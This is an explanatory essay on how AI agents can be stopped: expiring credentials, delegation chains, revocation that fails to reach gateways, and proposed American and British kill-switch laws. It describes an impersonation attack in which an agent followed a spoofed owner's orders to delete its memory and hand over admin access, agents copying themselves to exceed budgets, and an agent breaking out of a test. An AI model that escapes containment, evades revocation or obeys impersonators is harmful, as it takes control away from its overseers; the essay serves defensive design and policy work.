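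Anyone who stole the parent's heartbeat key could sign new heartbeats indefinitely, and the services would accept them until somebody told them over the network to stop, so Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the maximum delay rises from 40 seconds to 70, while a fast clock makes the service reject genuine heartbeats. Deochake ran the tests on a single workstation with simulated network faults, so they don't show how the design would perform in a real failure across several data centres.

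### Delays that add up along a chain

Most systems don't check the whole chain of delegation behind an agent at every request. Suppose an operator authorises agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. Each permission lasts ten minutes, and the services that accept it check nothing else. An agent can grant a new permission as long as its own is valid.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The operator renews A's permission until 12:10, then decides not to renew it again. |
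| Just before 12:10 | A renews B's permission until 12:20. |
| Just before 12:20 | B renews C's permission until 12:30. |
| 12:30 | C finally stops. |

The longest delay is 30 minutes, although no permission lasts more than ten. If no child's permission may outlast its parent's, all three agents stop at 12:10. For a chain of *n* delegations, each lasting *T*, this rule cuts the longest delay from *n* × *T* to *T*. The IETF draft *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (2026), which is not an adopted internet standard, includes this rule.

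The rule leaves agents lower in the chain less able to survive an outage. Suppose the issuer grants permission to A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. Each agent collects a new ten-minute permission from its parent every two minutes, and the issuer goes offline just before A's renewal. A has eight minutes left, and B and C have at most eight. When the issuer returns, the new permission may take two minutes to reach B and another two to reach C, so C is sure to work without a break only if the outage lasts less than four minutes. In general, if permissions last *L* minutes and are renewed every *R* minutes, an agent *n* steps from the issuer can rely on surviving only outages shorter than *L* − *n* × *R* minutes. Parents that pass on each renewal immediately avoid most of this loss.

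*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) considers a specialist agent authorised by two other agents. If one of them withdraws its permission, the specialist should keep working for the other. Software that stops everything below the withdrawn link would stop the specialist and all its sub-agents. Software that follows links only within one company makes the opposite mistake, because it leaves a sub-agent at another company running after its only source of authority has gone.

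*VERA*'s rule stops an agent exactly when it no longer has an unbroken chain of permission from a trusted starting point. In 500 recorded runs of agent software, the rule preserved 320 shared agents that the simpler method would have stopped. Those runs repeated only 25 combinations of task and input, so they are weak evidence of how common sharing is. The software also has to check simultaneous withdrawals together. If both of a shared agent's parents withdraw permission at once and the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds a remaining parent each time and fails to stop the agent.

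A correct decision to revoke an agent's permission still has to reach the machines that enforce it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways, servers that pass agents' requests on to tools. Two receivers each relayed revocations to four gateways, and the researchers cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked successful to the sender. The disconnected gateways let through all 112 requests they received, about half of the total. No protocol can inform a gateway that is cut off, but a gateway with a clock can still reject a permission that has expired.

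Agents that copy themselves can exceed their budgets. If an agent with a budget of 100 units makes two copies, and each inherits its permission, the copies can spend 200 between them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose dividing the budget among the copies and checking every important action against a central record. The check also catches a copy that was offline when its ancestor lost permission and later presents an old grant. When the record is unreachable, those actions have to wait or fail, so its outages stop honest agents just as the issuer's do.

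### What expiry leaves behind

An expired credential blocks new requests to services that check it. It doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment, and work the agent has already handed to someone else may continue.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has made a reservation with one company and placed a job in a queue. Its operator cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees the program exit. A worker elsewhere then takes the job from the queue and turns the reservation into a purchase, because nothing at that stage checks the token. In Zhu and Wang's tests, neither cancelling a task nor withdrawing permission in a central record stopped this kind of job. The job failed only when the service that would carry it out had also installed a block.

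A system can build such a block by numbering each version of an agent's authority, as Chubby numbers its locks. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 and then waits in a queue. Meanwhile, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which creates version 42. The program at the end of the queue then rejects the order because it was approved under the old version.

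Sub-agents may have credentials of their own, such as a password that a user typed in or a permission from another company. These don't expire when the parent agent's credentials do. An operator who wants to stop everything needs a list of these credentials, and some of the services may not respond. Zhu and Wang's system reports that the old permission can cause no further actions, that it still can, or that this is unknown, and it never treats a missing reply as success.

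Other people may also rely on the agent. Customers notice quickly when an agent stops answering them. But an agent that watches a server for faults sends no alerts when there are no faults, and none after its credentials expire, so the owner may not discover the gap until something breaks.

### Stopping at once or at a safe point

An agent might move customer records between two databases by deleting each record from the old one and then writing it to the new one. If its token expires between those steps, a record is lost. Writing first and deleting second would leave a duplicate, which is easier to repair. Within a single database, it is better still to group the steps into one transaction that either completes or has no effect. Such transactions seldom work across companies, so an agent arranging a trip may lose its permission after paying for the flight and before booking the hotel.

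An agent that knows its expiry time can avoid some of these failures by not starting a ten-minute job with four minutes left. For that to work, it has to renew well before expiry, so that if renewal fails, it still has time to finish the job.

An operator could also grant a grace period for finishing work. Deochake's agents made four calls a second, and at that rate five extra minutes would allow about 1,200 actions. That is reasonable for an agent whose scheduled term has ended, but not for one that an attacker may control. A narrower grace period could let the agent only cancel reservations, undo its latest changes and record where it stopped. An attacker could still do harm with those powers, for example by cancelling a thousand genuine bookings. If the operator suspects the agent, a person or a separate program should do the cleanup.

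An agent can't tell why its renewals have stopped, so a sensible rule is for it to start nothing new after a failed renewal, use the remaining time to reach a safe point, and stop completely when its credentials expire. An operator who suspects an agent can also issue a signed stop order, which the services the agent uses enforce immediately.

### A stranger with the owner's name

Many agents take instructions in ordinary language, and anyone can send an unsigned stop order. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) documents such a case. In the study, 20 researchers spent two weeks testing OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, their own files and access to Discord, a chat service.

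One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed that the account wasn't the owner's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed instructions to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and change who had administrator access.

If the agent had only shut down, the owner could have restarted it. Losing its memory and administrator access was much worse, but the agent applied the same weak identity check to all three requests. Expiring credentials would not have helped, because the agent's permissions were valid throughout. The agent needed a check that didn't depend on the language model's judgement, such as a program that compared the sender's account number with the owner's before passing on any such request. Even that would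 fail if somebody stole the owner's account, so deleting files or transferring control should probably also require a signature from a separate device.

### When the model's own chain of authority is compromised

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Claude normally takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build products on it and from users. The constitution also covers cases where this chain of authority has been compromised, for example because somebody has stolen the model or is training it without authorisation.

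If Claude has strong evidence of this, or if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, then under the constitution Claude should withdraw its help and become "safely passive and non-participatory". Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Unlike a prime minister's letter to a submarine, these instructions don't allow retaliation or a change of commander.

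The rule applies when there is evidence of compromise, not when permission is missing. Claude isn't supposed to stop merely because it has heard nothing from Anthropic, so in this respect it fails open. If someone steals the model and nothing in its input reveals the theft, it will keep working for the thief.

Claude also has little means of checking whether it has been stolen. It learns about its situation mostly from text, and whoever runs the model can control that text. A thief can supply reassuring messages, and a stranger can tell a legitimate copy that it has been stolen, in the hope that it will stop working for its owner.

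False alarms would probably outnumber real ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in a million takes place on a stolen copy, that Claude recognises 90% of those, and that it wrongly suspects theft in one legitimate conversation in 10,000. In a million conversations, it would on average withdraw its help wrongly about 100 times and rightly 0.9 times, so more than 99% of its withdrawals would be mistakes. Demanding strong evidence reduces false alarms but also makes a careful thief harder to detect.

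Those mistakes do less harm if the model responds only by becoming passive. A model that wrongly concludes that Anthropic has been captured will then refuse some work, but acting against the supposed captors could do serious damage. Refusal still hurts people who depend on the model, and a thief who has the whole model can retrain it to ignore the constitution. The rule is useful as a backup, but protecting the model from theft and controlling access to its training matter more.

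### Stop orders in American and British proposals

Instead of expiring permission, lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed giving officials the power to issue stop orders for AI systems.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the American bill on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that, two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also cites the June order that led Anthropic to disable two models, and says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

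The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off individual users and shut the whole system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

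- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from those monitoring it
- a loss of control, such as the system pursuing goals its developer didn't intend.

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

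The bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agent got out, since the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also concerns systems that a company offers to others, and an unreleased model isn't one of them.

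In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in early January.

The British proposal is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. According to the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a campaign group that supports it, regulations could give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. Sobel told the Commons that the power would cover cyberattacks by AI and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He wanted ministers to be able to act on "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong", whereas the American bill requires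 an incident to have happened first.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar proposal in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposts a BBC report.

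That is a good objection when the danger comes from a model on foreign servers. It is weaker against Sobel's second case, because closing a British data centre would interrupt dangerous development there, even if the developer later moved abroad.

In mid-October the government proposed its own addition to the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Without the government's support, Sobel's shutdown power has little chance of becoming law.

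### If the office that gives the order fails

Renewal and stop orders go wrong in different ways when someone impersonates or captures the responsible office, or when nobody can reach it.

| Failure | Expiring credentials | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonated | An impostor without the signing key can't renew anything. One with the key can keep dangerous agents running. | A convincing forgery can stop a healthy system. |
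| Captured | The captor can refuse honest agents and renew dangerous ones. | The captor can stop honest companies and leave dangerous systems alone. |
| Unreachable | Honest and dangerous agents all stop. | Honest and dangerous systems all keep running, unless their operators act. |

Someone could impersonate the Secretary and forge a shutdown order. The American bill doesn't say how a company should check that an order is genuine, though the department's rules could add a procedure. A company that obeyed a forged order would have to confirm its compliance to the real Secretary, which would expose the forgery, but only after the shutdown. The company could telephone the department before obeying. The bill requires it to act "as soon as practicable", and the Secretary could impose penalties only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so a short delay to check would probably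 be safe. A signature that the company could verify itself would be quicker and would work even if the telephones were down.

*Captured.* A Secretary who wanted to punish a particular company would need to allege an incident, consult two other officials and report to Congress. Those officials might serve the same president, and the first appeal goes back to the Secretary. The courts are the main independent check, but a company could lose days of business before a judge ruled. Whoever captured the office could also do harm by withholding an order, because under the bill the Secretary "may" issue one but never has to. Sobel's amendment would likewise give the decision to a minister. An order to close a whole data centre would cut off its other customers, though the amendment would also let the minister target only the AI systems inside.

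If a cyberattack disabled the Department of Homeland Security, it could not order AI systems to shut down, and they would keep running, including one responsible for the attack. The company operating that system could still shut it down, because the American bill would require the company to maintain that ability even without an order.
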